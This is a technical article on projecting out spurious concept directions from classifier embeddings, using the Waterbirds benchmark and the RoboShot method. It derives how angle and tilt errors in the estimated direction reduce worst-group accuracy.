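# How noise in estimated concept directions limits the removal of spurious features from classifiers

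## Spurious features and the accuracy lost before any removal

A spurious feature is a property of an input that accompanies the correct class in most of a classifier's training examples but points to the wrong class in some others. Photographs of ducks and gulls mostly show water, so a network that learns to tell waterbirds from landbirds can score well using the background alone, but it then fails on a duck in a forest. One remedy is to retrain the network on better-balanced data. Another is to estimate the direction in the network's internal representation along which "water background" varies and project it out, without retraining. This takes little compute and can work. On a standard bird benchmark, *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) raised accuracy on the hardest group of images by up to 17.9 percentage points by suppressing spurious directions, and *Quantifying Structure in CLIP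 Embeddings* (2025) reports an improvement of 22.6% from removing background concepts.

The estimated direction is never exact, so removing it leaves some information about the background and takes out some information about the bird. The accuracy gained therefore depends on how much accuracy the spurious feature takes away and how far off the estimate is. We discuss the loss from the spurious feature first because it exists even when the direction is known perfectly.

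### Representations, directions and groups

A neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, called the input's representation or embedding. The list has 512 entries in one common version of CLIP, a network that embeds images and texts in the same space. A linear classifier multiplies each entry by a weight, adds the products and compares the sum with a threshold. In most image networks, the last layer, or head, is a linear classifier. A zero-shot classifier, which needs no training on the task, compares the image's embedding with the text embeddings of the class names ("a waterbird", "a landbird") and picks the class with the larger inner product. With two classes, this is also a linear classifier, whose weights are the difference between the two text embeddings.

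A concept direction is the vector in this space along which one concept varies, for example from land background to water background. In *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023) assume that every representation is a mixture of such directions, all of unit length and at right angles to each other. They sort the features these directions represent into three types. A helpful feature indicates the correct class in every group. A spurious feature influences the classifier but favors the wrong class in some groups. A benign feature is in the representation but does not separate the classes.

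Removal means subtracting from a representation x its component along a direction v:

x − (x·v / v·v) v

Removal leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. An example from Adila and colleagues shows why it can help. A landbird photographed over water has an embedding of 0.7 on the water direction and 0.3 on the landbird direction. The waterbird class vector is 0.4 water plus 0.6 waterbird, and the landbird class vector is 0.4 land plus 0.6 landbird, where land is the exact opposite of water and landbird the exact opposite of waterbird. The image scores 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10 for waterbird and −0.10 for landbird, so the classifier wrongly chooses waterbird. The bird's own signal is correct, but the background outweighs it. Subtracting the water component exactly changes the scores to −0.18 for waterbird and 0.18 for landbird, which corrects the prediction.

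This example uses the Waterbirds benchmark. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of an existing photograph collection and pasting them onto ocean or natural lake scenes for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest scenes for land. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each bird type appears on its usual background and 5% on the other, so only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each bird type appears equally often on both backgrounds, so that the rare combinations have enough images for a fair measurement.

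Bird type and background together make four groups. The background matches the correct class in the two aligned groups (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land) but not in the two conflicting groups. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over all four, and it is used because a high average can hide poor accuracy in one group. After ordinary training, a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, reached 97.3% on average but 60.0% in its worst group. Sagawa and colleagues computed that average with the groups weighted by their share of the training set, so the aligned groups dominate it. Methods designed for the problem have since done far better. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists one that reaches 93.5% in the worst group on the same benchmark when trained with group labels.

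### Why a classifier gives weight to the background

A feature that misleads on 5% of examples is right on the other 95%, so training for average accuracy favors using it. Two other mechanisms can increase its weight well beyond what average accuracy would justify.

The first concerns memorisation. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, simulated data with 100 helpful and 100 spurious coordinates. They made the helpful coordinates much noisier (variance 100 against 1) and put 90% of the examples in groups where the spurious feature agreed with the label. The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a small model that could not fit all its training data. Very large models fitted every training example and had worst-group errors near 55%. A large model that predicts from the spurious feature has to memorise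 only the 10% of examples where that feature conflicts with the label, while one that predicts from the helpful feature has to memorise every example that the noise has pushed to the wrong side. Training favours the solution with less to memorise. When the researchers set the mean of the spurious coordinates to zero but kept their noise, increasing model size no longer raised worst-group error.

The second mechanism is the speed at which a network learns the spurious feature. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analyse a two-layer network whose inputs consist of a helpful vector, a spurious vector at right angles to it, and Gaussian noise. In the first training steps, the spurious feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to its squared length and to how much more often it occurs in one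 class than in the other. Somewhat later, the helpful feature's contribution on majority examples is at most about √2 times the spurious feature's noise-to-signal ratio divided by the helpful feature's. If the background's noise-to-signal ratio is a tenth of the bird's, that bound is about 0.14, against a target output of 1.

Zero-shot classifiers are not trained on the task, but they have a similar problem with spurious features. Adila and colleagues attribute the water component in the text embedding of "waterbird" to the many images in the original training data that had such descriptions and contained water.

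### A model with three features

To put numbers on the loss, Adila and colleagues use a model small enough to solve by hand (they use it for a simulation, in an appendix). The space has three axes at right angles: helpful, spurious and benign, in that order. The vector for class 1 is (1, 1, 1) and the vector for class 0 is (−1, −1, 1). An input with coordinates (p, q, r) then scores p + q + r for class 1 and −p − q + r for class 0. The classifier picks the larger, so only the difference matters:

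2(p + q)

The benign coordinate r cancels because it adds the same amount to both scores, whatever its value and however noisy it is. It would matter only if the class vectors differed along it. The helpful and spurious coordinates remain, and the classifier gives them equal weight, so the background affects its decision as much as the bird does.

The inputs come from four Gaussian groups of 2,500 examples each. The helpful feature has strength h, the spurious feature has strength s, and the noise on each axis has standard deviation σ. On the helpful axis, the mean is h for class 1 and −h for class 0. On the spurious axis, the mean is s for class 1 and −s for class 0 in the aligned groups, and these signs are reversed in the conflicting groups. The mean on the benign axis is 0.5 in all four groups.

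Consider class 1. In its aligned group p + q has mean h + s. The noise on the two axes is independent, so the variances add to 2σ² and the standard deviation of the sum is σ√2. The classifier is right whenever p + q is positive. With Φ for the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, this gives

aligned accuracy = Φ((h + s) / (σ√2))

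conflicting accuracy = Φ((h − s) / (σ√2))

For class 0 every sign flips and the two results are the same.

Adila and colleagues set h = s = 1 and σ = 0.5. Accuracy is then Φ(2.83), or about 99.8%, on the aligned groups and Φ(0), or exactly 50%, on the conflicting groups, where bird and background cancel and only noise determines the prediction. The table repeats the calculation for other spurious strengths, and all of its entries are calculated from the model. The last column weights the groups as in the Waterbirds training set, where 95% of the examples are aligned.

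| Spurious strength s | Aligned groups | Conflicting groups | Average, equal groups | Average, 95% aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.3% | 76.0% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 50.0% | 74.9% | 97.3% |
| 1.5 | 99.98% | 24.0% | 62.0% | 96.2% |

Between s = 0.5 and s = 1.5 the last column hardly moves, while the conflicting groups fall from 76% to 24%. Anyone who watched only the average on data resembling the training set would see three nearly identical classifiers. (That the middle value equals the 97.3% measured for the ResNet-50 is a coincidence, since nobody fitted the model's parameters to Waterbirds.)

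At s = 1.5, accuracy on the conflicting groups is below 50%. Less noise would not help, because as σ shrinks, accuracy on these groups approaches 0% if the spurious feature is stronger than the helpful one, and 100% if it is weaker. Real classifiers can also fall below 50%. Adila and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 27.9% for a zero-shot CLIP classifier on Waterbirds, where the bird is the helpful feature and the background is the spurious one.

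Training for average accuracy does not fix the problem in this model, because some reliance on the background raises the average. Suppose the classifier's weight on the spurious axis can vary, with h = s = 1 and 95% of the examples aligned. With no weight on that axis, average accuracy is 97.7%. A spurious weight of 0.3, against 1 for the helpful axis, raises the average to 98.9% but lowers accuracy on the conflicting groups to 91.0%. The equal weighting in the class vectors relies on the background far more than is best for the average, so it lowers average accuracy as well.

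Every figure depends on whether σ = 0.5 is a variance or a standard deviation. The appendix gives the groups' distribution as a normal with the mean followed by σ times the identity matrix. Read strictly, this makes 0.5 the variance and the standard deviation about 0.71. But the main text writes σ² for its other noise terms, and the appendix drops the square from those too, so 0.5 is at least as likely to be the standard deviation. All calculations here and in later sections treat it as the standard deviation. If it were the variance, accuracy at s = 1 would be 97.7% on the aligned groups and still 50% on the conflicting groups. Accuracy on the conflicting groups would be 69.1% at s = 0.5 and 30.9% at s = 1.5, so it would still decline as the spurious strength grows, but somewhat less steeply.

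### The same trade-off in general form

Three axes and equal weights may look like a special case chosen for convenience. A result by Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, shows that the structure is more general. They allow any number of dimensions and any noise covariance, provided that all groups share it. Two vectors describe the data: the core difference, which is the gap between the mean embeddings of the two classes on the same background, and the spurious difference, which is the gap between the mean embeddings of the two backgrounds within one class. Take the inner product of the classifier's weights with each difference and divide by the standard deviation of the classifier's score. Call the results C (core) and S (spurious). When the classifier leans towards the spurious feature in the usual way, the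 worst-group error is

Φ(S/2 − C/2)

In the three-feature model, the core difference has length 2h and the spurious difference has length 2s. With weights of 1 on both axes, the score has standard deviation σ√2, so the error is Φ((s − h) / (σ√2)), which is one minus the conflicting accuracy above. The error therefore depends on how closely the weights align with each difference, multiplied by the size of that difference. Park and colleagues turn this into a training method that penalises S and rewards C. Removal targets only S and does not change how the network is trained.

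Their proof also shows where the weights come from. It assumes a correlation so extreme that the conflicting groups are almost absent from training. Ordinary training then finds a classifier whose weights are proportional to the sum of the two differences, adjusted for the noise covariance. In the three-feature model, those weights are h on the helpful axis and s on the spurious axis. At h = s = 1 they match the equal weights of the class vectors, so the model's central case is also what a classifier would learn from data without conflicting examples. For other values of s, the table's fixed class vectors misstate how accurate a trained head would be on the conflicting groups. They give 76% at s = 0.5, where a trained head would reach about 91%, and 24% at s = 1.5, where it would reach about 8%.

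Both formulas assume Gaussian noise with the same spread in every group. Park and colleagues defend the shared spread by citing earlier findings that deep embeddings have a dominant common covariance and that the spreads within classes converge during training. The formulas also assume that groups differ only in class and spurious feature, which is harder to defend. The 2020 simulations by Sagawa and colleagues make the same assumption, and the researchers point out that in real data one group may, for instance, have more label noise than another. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a known error in Waterbirds, where three landbird species are labelled as waterbirds. A classifier that correctly recognises one of these birds as a landbird is marked wrong, and editing the representation cannot recover the accuracy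 lost this way.

### What an exact removal would recover

Suppose an engineer knows the spurious axis of the three-feature model exactly, projects it out, and leaves the class vectors unchanged. The difference in scores shrinks to 2p, and accuracy in all four groups becomes Φ(h/σ) = Φ(2), about 97.7%. This is higher than the 92.1% in the first row of the table because projection removes the noise along the spurious axis as well as the signal.

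Relative to this ceiling, a spurious feature lowers accuracy on the conflicting groups by 21.7 percentage points at strength 0.5, 47.7 at strength 1 and 73.7 at strength 1.5. Removing the feature slightly lowers accuracy on the aligned groups, from 99.8% to 97.7% at strength 1, because they lose a cue that favoured the correct class. Adila and colleagues see the same tradeoff in real embeddings, where removal moves conflicting images away from the wrong side of the decision boundary and aligned images closer to it.

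These losses follow from the class vectors and the group means, so they would be just as large if the spurious direction were known exactly. Estimation noise matters only when someone tries to recover the lost accuracy, because in practice removal uses a direction estimated from labelled examples or text prompts. The angle error θ is the angle between the estimated direction and the true spurious direction. The part of this error that harms the classifier is usually the lean towards the helpful feature, which the tilt ε measures as the helpful component of the estimated direction divided by its spurious component. If the estimate has no benign component, ε equals the tangent of θ, up to sign. With zero tilt, removal recovers the full 47.7 points at strength 1.

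## What removal gains when the direction leans towards the helpful feature

Adila and colleagues designed their removal method, RoboShot, with inexact directions in mind. It prompts a language model for the spurious differences between two classes, embeds the answers (for example "water background" and "land background") and uses the difference between the two embeddings as the estimated direction. A worked example in their paper shows that removing a slightly wrong direction can still correct a wrong prediction.

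### The landbird over water, with an imperfect direction

The image is again 0.7 water + 0.3 landbird, which scores 0.10 for waterbird and −0.10 for landbird. This time the estimated direction is 0.9 water + 0.1 landbird. Its inner product with the image is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and its squared length is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Removal therefore subtracts 0.66 / 0.82 ≈ 0.805 times the direction:

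water: 0.7 − 0.805 × 0.9 = −0.0244

landbird: 0.3 − 0.805 × 0.1 = 0.2195

The water component ends up slightly past zero, and the landbird component shrinks by about a quarter. The edited image scores −0.1415 for waterbird and 0.1415 for landbird, so the prediction is now correct, though the margin is somewhat smaller than the 0.18 from exact removal.

The result depends on which bird the direction leans towards. If the estimate had been 0.9 water + 0.1 waterbird, the same image would have scored 0.207 for landbird, which is higher than after exact removal. But a landbird over land would have scored lower. The table gives the landbird score of both images, calculated with the same class vectors. A positive score means a correct prediction.

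| Image | No removal | Exact direction | Leaning towards landbird | Leaning towards waterbird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird over water (conflicting) | −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.141 | 0.207 |
| Landbird over land (aligned) | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.240 | 0.122 |

The direction can lean much further towards landbird before the correction fails. The limit is 0.7 water + 0.3 landbird, a tilt of 3/7 or an angle error of about 23 degrees. At that point the estimated direction is the same as that of the image's own embedding, so removal subtracts the whole embedding.

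### The general case with a frozen head

Calculating a group's accuracy takes more than one image, so we use the three-feature model, in which the benign axis cancels and only two axes affect the decision. With the helpful coordinate first, the frozen head has weights (1, 1) and the estimated direction is (ε, 1). Waterbird and water are both positive, so ε is positive when the direction mixes water with waterbird and negative when it mixes water with landbird. In the worked example ε is −1/9, but correlated training data tend to make it positive because water and waterbirds occur together.

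Removal edits the input, but the score comes out the same if we leave the input alone and subtract the component from the weights instead:

(1, 1) − [(1 + ε) / (1 + ε²)] (ε, 1) = [(1 − ε) / (1 + ε²)] (1, −ε)

Multiplying all weights by the same positive number changes no prediction. So as long as ε is below 1, the classifier decides by the sign of p − εq, where p is the helpful coordinate and q is the spurious one (the background). The −εq term remains because the estimated direction is inexact; removing the exact direction would leave only p.

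With both features at strength 1, the mean of p − εq for class 1 is 1 − ε in the aligned group and 1 + ε in the conflicting group. Its standard deviation is σ√(1 + ε²), where σ is the standard deviation of the input noise on each axis. Class 0 is the mirror image. For |ε| below 1 this gives

worst-group accuracy = Φ((1 − |ε|) / (σ√(1 + ε²)))

With the angle error θ counted as positive, the same expression is Φ((cos θ − sin θ)/σ). The next table gives its values at σ = 0.5. Without removal, the worst-group accuracy is 50%.

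| Size of tilt | Angle error | Worst groups | Other groups | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 97.7% | 97.7% | 47.7 points |
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 96.3% | 98.6% | 46.3 points |
| 0.2 | 11.3° | 94.2% | 99.1% | 44.2 points |
| 0.3 | 16.7° | 91.0% | 99.4% | 41.0 points |
| 0.5 | 26.6° | 81.4% | 99.6% | 31.4 points |
| 0.7 | 35.0° | 68.8% | 99.7% | 18.8 points |
| approaching 1 | 45° | 50% | 99.8% | 0 |

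Removal keeps more than nine tenths of the possible gain when the direction is off by 11 degrees, but increasing the error from 27 to 35 degrees lowers worst-group accuracy by another 12.6 points. If 0.5 is the variance of the noise and not its standard deviation, worst-group accuracy is 92.1% with an exact direction, 86.6% at a tilt of 0.2 and 73.6% at 0.5. It still falls to 50% at a tilt of 1, because the noise level affects how steeply accuracy falls but not the tilt at which the gain ends.

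### Lost signal and returning background

In the two-axis model, the loss of task information is the smaller part of the damage from inexact removal, although discussions of inexact removal mostly stress it. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) warns that projecting out an estimated spurious subspace removes main-task information and so hurts the classifier, and *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites several earlier studies that suggest the same.

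*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that if a removed unit direction has inner product ρ with a direction worth keeping, the kept direction retains a squared length of 1 − ρ². At a tilt of 0.5, ρ² is 0.2, so the helpful axis keeps 80% of its squared length, or 89% of its length. That loss alone would lower accuracy from 97.7% to Φ(0.894/0.5), about 96.3%. The rest of the drop, to 81.4%, comes from the background that the tilted removal leaves in the score.

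*Hidden not Deleted* also describes a linear map that deletes one direction and keeps another at full length, provided the two are not parallel. With only two axes, such a map would not raise accuracy. Any linear map that sends (ε, 1) to zero leaves the frozen head with a multiple of p − εq, so it scales the bird's signal, the leaked background and the noise by the same factor.

### Which group becomes the worst

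When ε is positive, the background enters the score with a negative weight, so water counts slightly against waterbird. The aligned groups become the worst because their background now counts against the correct class. When ε is negative, the classifier keeps some of its original reliance on the background, and the conflicting groups remain the worst.

These two errors have opposite effects on average accuracy in ordinary validation data. Suppose 95% of the examples are aligned, as in the Waterbirds training set, and the tilt is 0.5 in size. Average accuracy before removal is 97.3%. A positive tilt lowers it to 82.4%, an obvious drop. A negative tilt raises it to 98.7%, even though accuracy on the worst groups is 81.4% in both cases. An engineer who checks only the average would accept the second removal as a success.

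### Why the gain ends at 45 degrees

At ε = −1, the estimated direction is (−1, 1), which is perpendicular to the head's weights (1, 1). Removing it from an input therefore cannot change the score, and accuracy on the conflicting groups stays at 50%. At ε = 1, the estimated direction is (1, 1), which is parallel to the weights, so removing it sets every input's score to zero and leaves every input tied.

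When ε exceeds 1, removal reverses the sign of the helpful weight. This weight starts at 1, and removal subtracts ε(1 + ε)/(1 + ε²), which is greater than 1 whenever ε is. At ε = 1.2 it subtracts 1.08, so the helpful weight becomes slightly negative and the bird counts as evidence against its own class. The spurious weight is positive again, so in the conflicting groups both features push towards the wrong class. Accuracy there is about 0.2%, compared with 50% with no removal.

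The change is more gradual on the negative side. As ε falls below −1, accuracy on the conflicting groups declines smoothly from 50% towards 2.3%, the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the background.

### Unequal features and unequal weights

Let the features have strengths h and s, and let the frozen head have a positive weight a on the helpful axis and b on the spurious axis. The same subtraction leaves weights proportional to (a − bε)(1, −ε). For every ε below a/b,

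worst-group accuracy = Φ((h − |ε|s) / (σ√(1 + ε²)))

The head's weights no longer appear in the formula. Removing one direction from a plane leaves a single line, and the frozen head only determines which end of that line is classified as "waterbird". This assignment is wrong once ε exceeds a/b.

Whether removal helps does depend on the weights. Before removal, the head classifies by p + (b/a)q, so its background weight relative to its bird weight is b/a. After removal, the relative weight has size |ε|. Removal raises worst-group accuracy if |ε| is smaller than b/a and ε is below the inversion point a/b.

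With equal weights, the break-even tilt is therefore 1 regardless of feature strength. At smaller tilts, the effect of removal does depend on feature strength. The following values use σ = 0.5, h = 1 and weights (1, 1).

| Size of tilt | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 76.0% | 50.0% | 24.0% |
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.2 | 96.1% | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
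| 0.7 | 85.7% | 68.8% | 46.7% |

A stronger spurious feature makes accuracy more sensitive to the tilt, because each unit of leaked weight carries more background signal. Accuracy drops below 50% once |ε| exceeds h/s, which is 3/7 in the worked example. But removing a stronger feature can also improve accuracy more. With a tilt of 0.5, removal raises worst-group accuracy by 43 points at s = 1.5, compared with 15 points at s = 0.5.

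A head trained on almost no conflicting examples behaves differently, because its weights are proportional to h and s. At s = 0.5, its relative background weight is 0.5, and it is right on 91.0% of conflicting examples before removal. Removal with a tilt of 0.2 raises worst-group accuracy to 96.1%, but a tilt of 0.7 lowers it to 85.7%. The less a classifier relies on the background, the more exact the direction has to be for removal to help. At s = 1.5, the trained head is right on only about 8% of conflicting examples, so removal greatly raises worst-group accuracy even with a tilt of 0.5. However, that head inverts at a smaller positive tilt, 2/3, or about 34 degrees.

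Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, derive a formula for the same situation, with both features at strength 1. They write α for the tilt and β for the ratio a/b. For the aligned groups, its numerator factors into (1 − α)(β − α), which is zero at α = 1, where the leaked background cancels the bird, and at α = β, where the removed direction is parallel to the head's weights. Both zeros agree with the derivation above.

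The printed denominator does not follow from the paper's general expression for projected Gaussian data. With an exact direction, the printed formula gives an accuracy of Φ(β), which would mean that the head's weights still affect accuracy when only the helpful coordinate is left. For α below β and noise of standard deviation 1, the general expression gives Φ((1 − α)/√(1 + α²)).

Removal looks less fragile under the corrected formula. Lu and colleagues conclude that accuracy after removal drops rapidly when the direction is inexact. At β = 1 and a tilt of 0.5, their printed formula gives less than 60%, while the corrected one gives 67.3%, down from 84.1% with an exact direction. The loss is still substantial, but accuracy drops abruptly only at the inversion point.

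### The RoboShot simulation

Adila and colleagues tested RoboShot on simulated data from the three-feature model, repeating the experiment 100 times. The direction they removed had a spurious component of 1, a random helpful component with mean zero, and a very small random benign component. The helpful component is the tilt, and they varied its spread to set the noise level. They report that the method works well up to noise of about 10–20% of the signal, recovering worst-group accuracy and improving average accuracy.

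The formula for removal alone agrees with this. Averaged over normally distributed tilts, it predicts a worst-group accuracy of 96.5% when the tilt has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 94.5% at 0.2. (If the simulation's noise levels are variances, the corresponding figures are about 91% and 85%, which fits "works well" less comfortably.)

Noise of 10–20% still permits a nearly full recovery, and the formula predicts that removal helps on average well beyond that range. The predicted average is about 83% at a standard deviation of 0.5 and about 60% at 1, where the noise is as large as the signal. But an engineer estimates a direction only once, and a single estimate can do much worse than the average. At a standard deviation of 1, about one estimate in six has a tilt above 1, which inverts the classifier and leaves worst-group accuracy below 1%.

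A second step in the simulation complicates the comparison. RoboShot also boosts a noisy helpful direction by adding the input's component along that direction, whereas removal would subtract it. Boosting an exact helpful direction without removing anything changes the head's effective weights from (1, 1) to (2, 1) and raises worst-group accuracy from 50% to 81.4%, compared with 97.7% for exact removal alone.

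The effect of adding boosting to removal depends on the order of the steps, and the paper has two versions. Its algorithm removes first and then boosts what is left. On two axes, everything left after removal lies on one line, so boosting multiplies all scores by the same factor. In the worked example, it raises the landbird score from 0.141 to 0.260 but changes no prediction. Its only benefit here is to delay inversion, from a tilt of 1 to a tilt of 2 if the helpful direction is exact.

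The paper's theoretical section instead computes both steps from the original input and adds the results, so the errors in the two directions partly average out. If both directions are equally noisy, the typical remaining background weight is about 30% smaller than with removal alone. At a noise level of 20%, this adds only about one percentage point of worst-group accuracy, so in the range that Adila and colleagues report, removal accounts for most of the recovery, whichever version they ran. Boosting matters more when the errors are larger. At a tilt of 0.5, an exact helpful direction would raise worst-group accuracy from 81.4% to 95.5% if the tilt is positive, or to 92.0% if it is negative.

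In a real embedding, removal leaves hundreds of dimensions rather than a single line, so a later boost can change predictions. Adila and colleagues measured the two steps separately on Waterbirds with the 512-dimensional version of CLIP. Worst-group accuracy was 27.9% at the start, 50.4% with removal alone, 30.2% with boosting alone and 54.4% with both. Boosting alone gained 2.3 points, far fewer than the 31 that the model predicts for an exact helpful direction. Across the four models they examined on Waterbirds, boosting mostly had little effect on the gap between the correct and wrong classes' scores. They take this as a sign that helpful descriptions are hard to extract for this dataset.

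## What remains of the spurious feature when there are many directions

With only a helpful and a spurious axis, any error in the estimated direction tilts it towards or away from the bird feature. In an embedding with 512 entries, the estimate can also be wrong in many other directions. The difference between the text embeddings of "water background" and "land background" may also contain some blue against brown, or open horizon against foliage, which do not separate waterbirds from landbirds. One degree of error in such a benign direction does less harm than one degree towards the bird feature, but there are hundreds of benign directions, and small errors along each can add up to a large angle.

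### How much spurious weight survives

Let the representation have k concept directions at right angles to each other, one of them spurious. An estimated direction of unit length at angle θ to the spurious one is

cos θ · (spurious direction) + sin θ · u

where the unit vector u is perpendicular to the spurious direction and contains all of the error. As in the two-axis case, removing this direction from the input changes the score exactly as removing it from the frozen head's weights would. Suppose the head has weight b on the spurious axis and no weight along u, which is the case when the error is purely benign. The inner product of the head's weights with the estimated direction is then b cos θ. Removal subtracts this multiple of the direction, so the spurious weight becomes

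b − b cos²θ = b sin²θ

The frozen head keeps a fraction sin²θ of its spurious weight, which is 3% at 10 degrees, 25% at 30 degrees and 50% at 45 degrees. The fraction is the same whether the error lies along one benign axis or is spread over hundreds.

If u has a component u_h along the helpful axis, where the head has weight a, the remaining spurious weight is b sin²θ − a·u_h sin θ cos θ. For small angles, the first term is roughly proportional to θ² and the second to θ. When a and b are both 1 and θ is 10 degrees, a purely benign error (u_h = 0) leaves a spurious weight of 0.03. An error purely along the helpful axis leaves −0.14 if u_h = 1 and 0.20 if u_h = −1.

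### Noise on every coordinate

Adila and colleagues give the estimated direction a fixed component along the true direction and an independent Gaussian error on every other coordinate, with standard deviation σ_insight (they call the language model's answers "insights"). This noise is separate from σ, the noise in the inputs. If the fixed component is 1, then tan θ is the length of the error, and the squared length of k − 1 independent errors averages (k − 1)σ²_insight. So

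tan²θ ≈ (k − 1)σ²_insight

and the surviving fraction of the spurious weight, sin²θ, is about (k − 1)σ²_insight / (1 + (k − 1)σ²_insight). The table gives the result for a noise of 0.2 on each coordinate, and the noise at which the angle error reaches 30 degrees.

| Number of concepts k | Angle error at noise 0.2 | Spurious weight left at noise 0.2 | Noise that gives 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16° | 7% | 0.41 |
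| 36 | 50° | 58% | 0.098 |
| 100 | 63° | 80% | 0.058 |
| 512 | 78° | 95% | 0.026 |

Removal takes out nearly all of the spurious weight with three concepts but almost none with 512, although each coordinate of the estimate is equally accurate in both cases. For a given angle, the tolerable noise per coordinate shrinks roughly as 1/√k and is 16 times smaller at 512 concepts than at three. A lucky estimate is unlikely to help, because the squared errors of 511 coordinates average out. At a noise of 0.2, the surviving fraction varies by only about 0.3 percentage points between estimates.

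The RoboShot simulation is therefore limited evidence about real embeddings. The method tolerates 10–20% noise there, but the simulation has only three axes, and the noise on the benign one is only 0.01. With 10% noise on every coordinate of a 512-dimensional embedding, about 84% of the spurious weight would remain.

When the direction is estimated from labelled examples, the noise per coordinate falls as the sample grows. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) derives this for a difference of group means. This noise can make removal fail. In a 1,024-dimensional simulation in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026), a new classifier could still detect a concept after its estimated direction was removed, although removing the true direction would have hidden it.

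### Error that points away from the task

To find the accuracy after a purely benign error, start again from a frozen head with weights of 1 on the helpful and spurious axes. Removal leaves it with three weights: 1 on the helpful axis, sin²θ on the spurious axis and −sin θ cos θ along the benign direction of the error. Let both features have strength 1 and let the benign features average zero. For class 1 in the conflicting group, the mean score is 1 − sin²θ, or cos²θ. The squares of the three weights add up to 1 + sin²θ, so

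worst-group accuracy = Φ(cos²θ / (σ√(1 + sin²θ)))

The table compares this with the two-axis formula, where all of the error lies along the helpful axis. As before, σ = 0.5, and worst-group accuracy without removal is 50%.

| Angle error | Error purely benign | Error purely along the helpful axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 15° | 96.5% | 92.1% |
| 30° | 91.0% | 76.8% |
| 45° | 79.3% | 50.0% |
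| 60° | 64.7% | 0.3% or 23.2% |

(At 60 degrees, the lower figure in the last column is for a positive tilt, which inverts the classifier.)

The angle alone is a poor predictor of whether a removal will work. At 45 degrees, removal still gains 29 points if the error is benign, but nothing if the error lies along the helpful axis.

A purely benign error also cannot make the conflicting groups worse than they were. With feature strengths h and s and head weights a and b, their accuracy is

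Φ((ah − bs sin²θ) / (σ√(a² + b² sin²θ)))

This accuracy falls steadily as θ grows and reaches its value without removal only at 90 degrees, where the estimated direction has no component along the spurious feature.

Independent noise in a large embedding causes mostly harmless error. If a 30-degree error is spread evenly over 511 coordinates, the typical tilt towards the helpful bird direction is about 0.026, or 1.5 degrees. Correlated training data can put far more of the error along that direction.

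Most estimates contain both kinds of error. Let ε be the tilt and B the length of the benign part, with the spurious component again equal to 1. After removal, the mean score for class 1 in the conflicting group is

(1 − ε²) / (1 + ε² + B²)

B appears only in the denominator, so the break-even tilt is still 1 for a head with equal weights. Benign error weakens the effect of removal, whether removal helps or hurts. At a tilt of 1.2, adding a noise of 0.2 on each of 510 benign coordinates raises conflicting accuracy from 0.2% to 48.9%, because the direction is then so weakly aligned with either feature that removing it hardly changes the score. At a tilt of 0.2, the same noise reduces worst-group accuracy from 94.2% to 52.6%.

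These results depend on the benign features averaging zero. The theory of Adila and colleagues assumes this, but their three-feature simulation sets the benign mean to 0.5. When the error is purely benign, removal gives the head a weight on the benign axis. A nonzero benign mean then adds a constant to every input's score, which shifts the decision threshold in favour of one class. Raising the benign mean from 0 to 0.5 lowers worst-group accuracy from 91.0% to 83.0% at 30 degrees and from 79.3% to 65.8% at 45 degrees. With the mean at 0.5, accuracy is below 50% beyond about 63 degrees, so removal does harm. Subtracting the average embedding of a balanced sample before the projection would correct the shift. Their simulation is hardly affected because its estimated directions have so little benign noise.

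### What the RoboShot theorems guarantee

Adila and colleagues prove two results about the average effect of their method under this noise model. Let α_s be an input's coefficient on a spurious concept before the edit and A_s its coefficient afterwards. The method removes S estimated spurious vectors and boosts R estimated helpful ones. The vector aimed at concept t has a fixed component γ_t along it. Theorem 4.1 bounds the average of A_s, written E[A_s], over draws of the noise:

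|E[A_s]| ≤ |α_s| · [(k − 1)σ²_insight / γ_s² + Σ σ²_insight / γ_t²]

The sum runs over all the other estimated vectors.

The proof writes the edited coefficient as a sum of products of the vectors' coordinates, each divided by a vector's squared length. A product that contains an independent, symmetric error to an odd power averages to zero, so only squares remain. The vector aimed at s leaves a fraction sin²θ of α_s, which is the error's share of that vector's squared length. The proof then replaces the squared length in the denominator with its smallest possible value, γ_s². This simplifies the bound but ignores that noise also lengthens the vector.

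The simplification makes the theorem uninformative when there are many concepts. If only one vector is removed, the sum is empty. With γ_s = 1 and a noise of 0.2, the theorem then guarantees that on average at most 8% of the spurious coefficient remains for three concepts. The bound exceeds 100% above 26 concepts and is about 2,000% at 512, although a projection of this kind cannot leave more than 100% on average.

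Corollary C.1.1, in the paper's appendix, keeps the noise in the denominator. It covers removal without boosting and replaces the first term with

(k − 1)σ²_insight / (γ_s² + (k − 1)σ²_insight)

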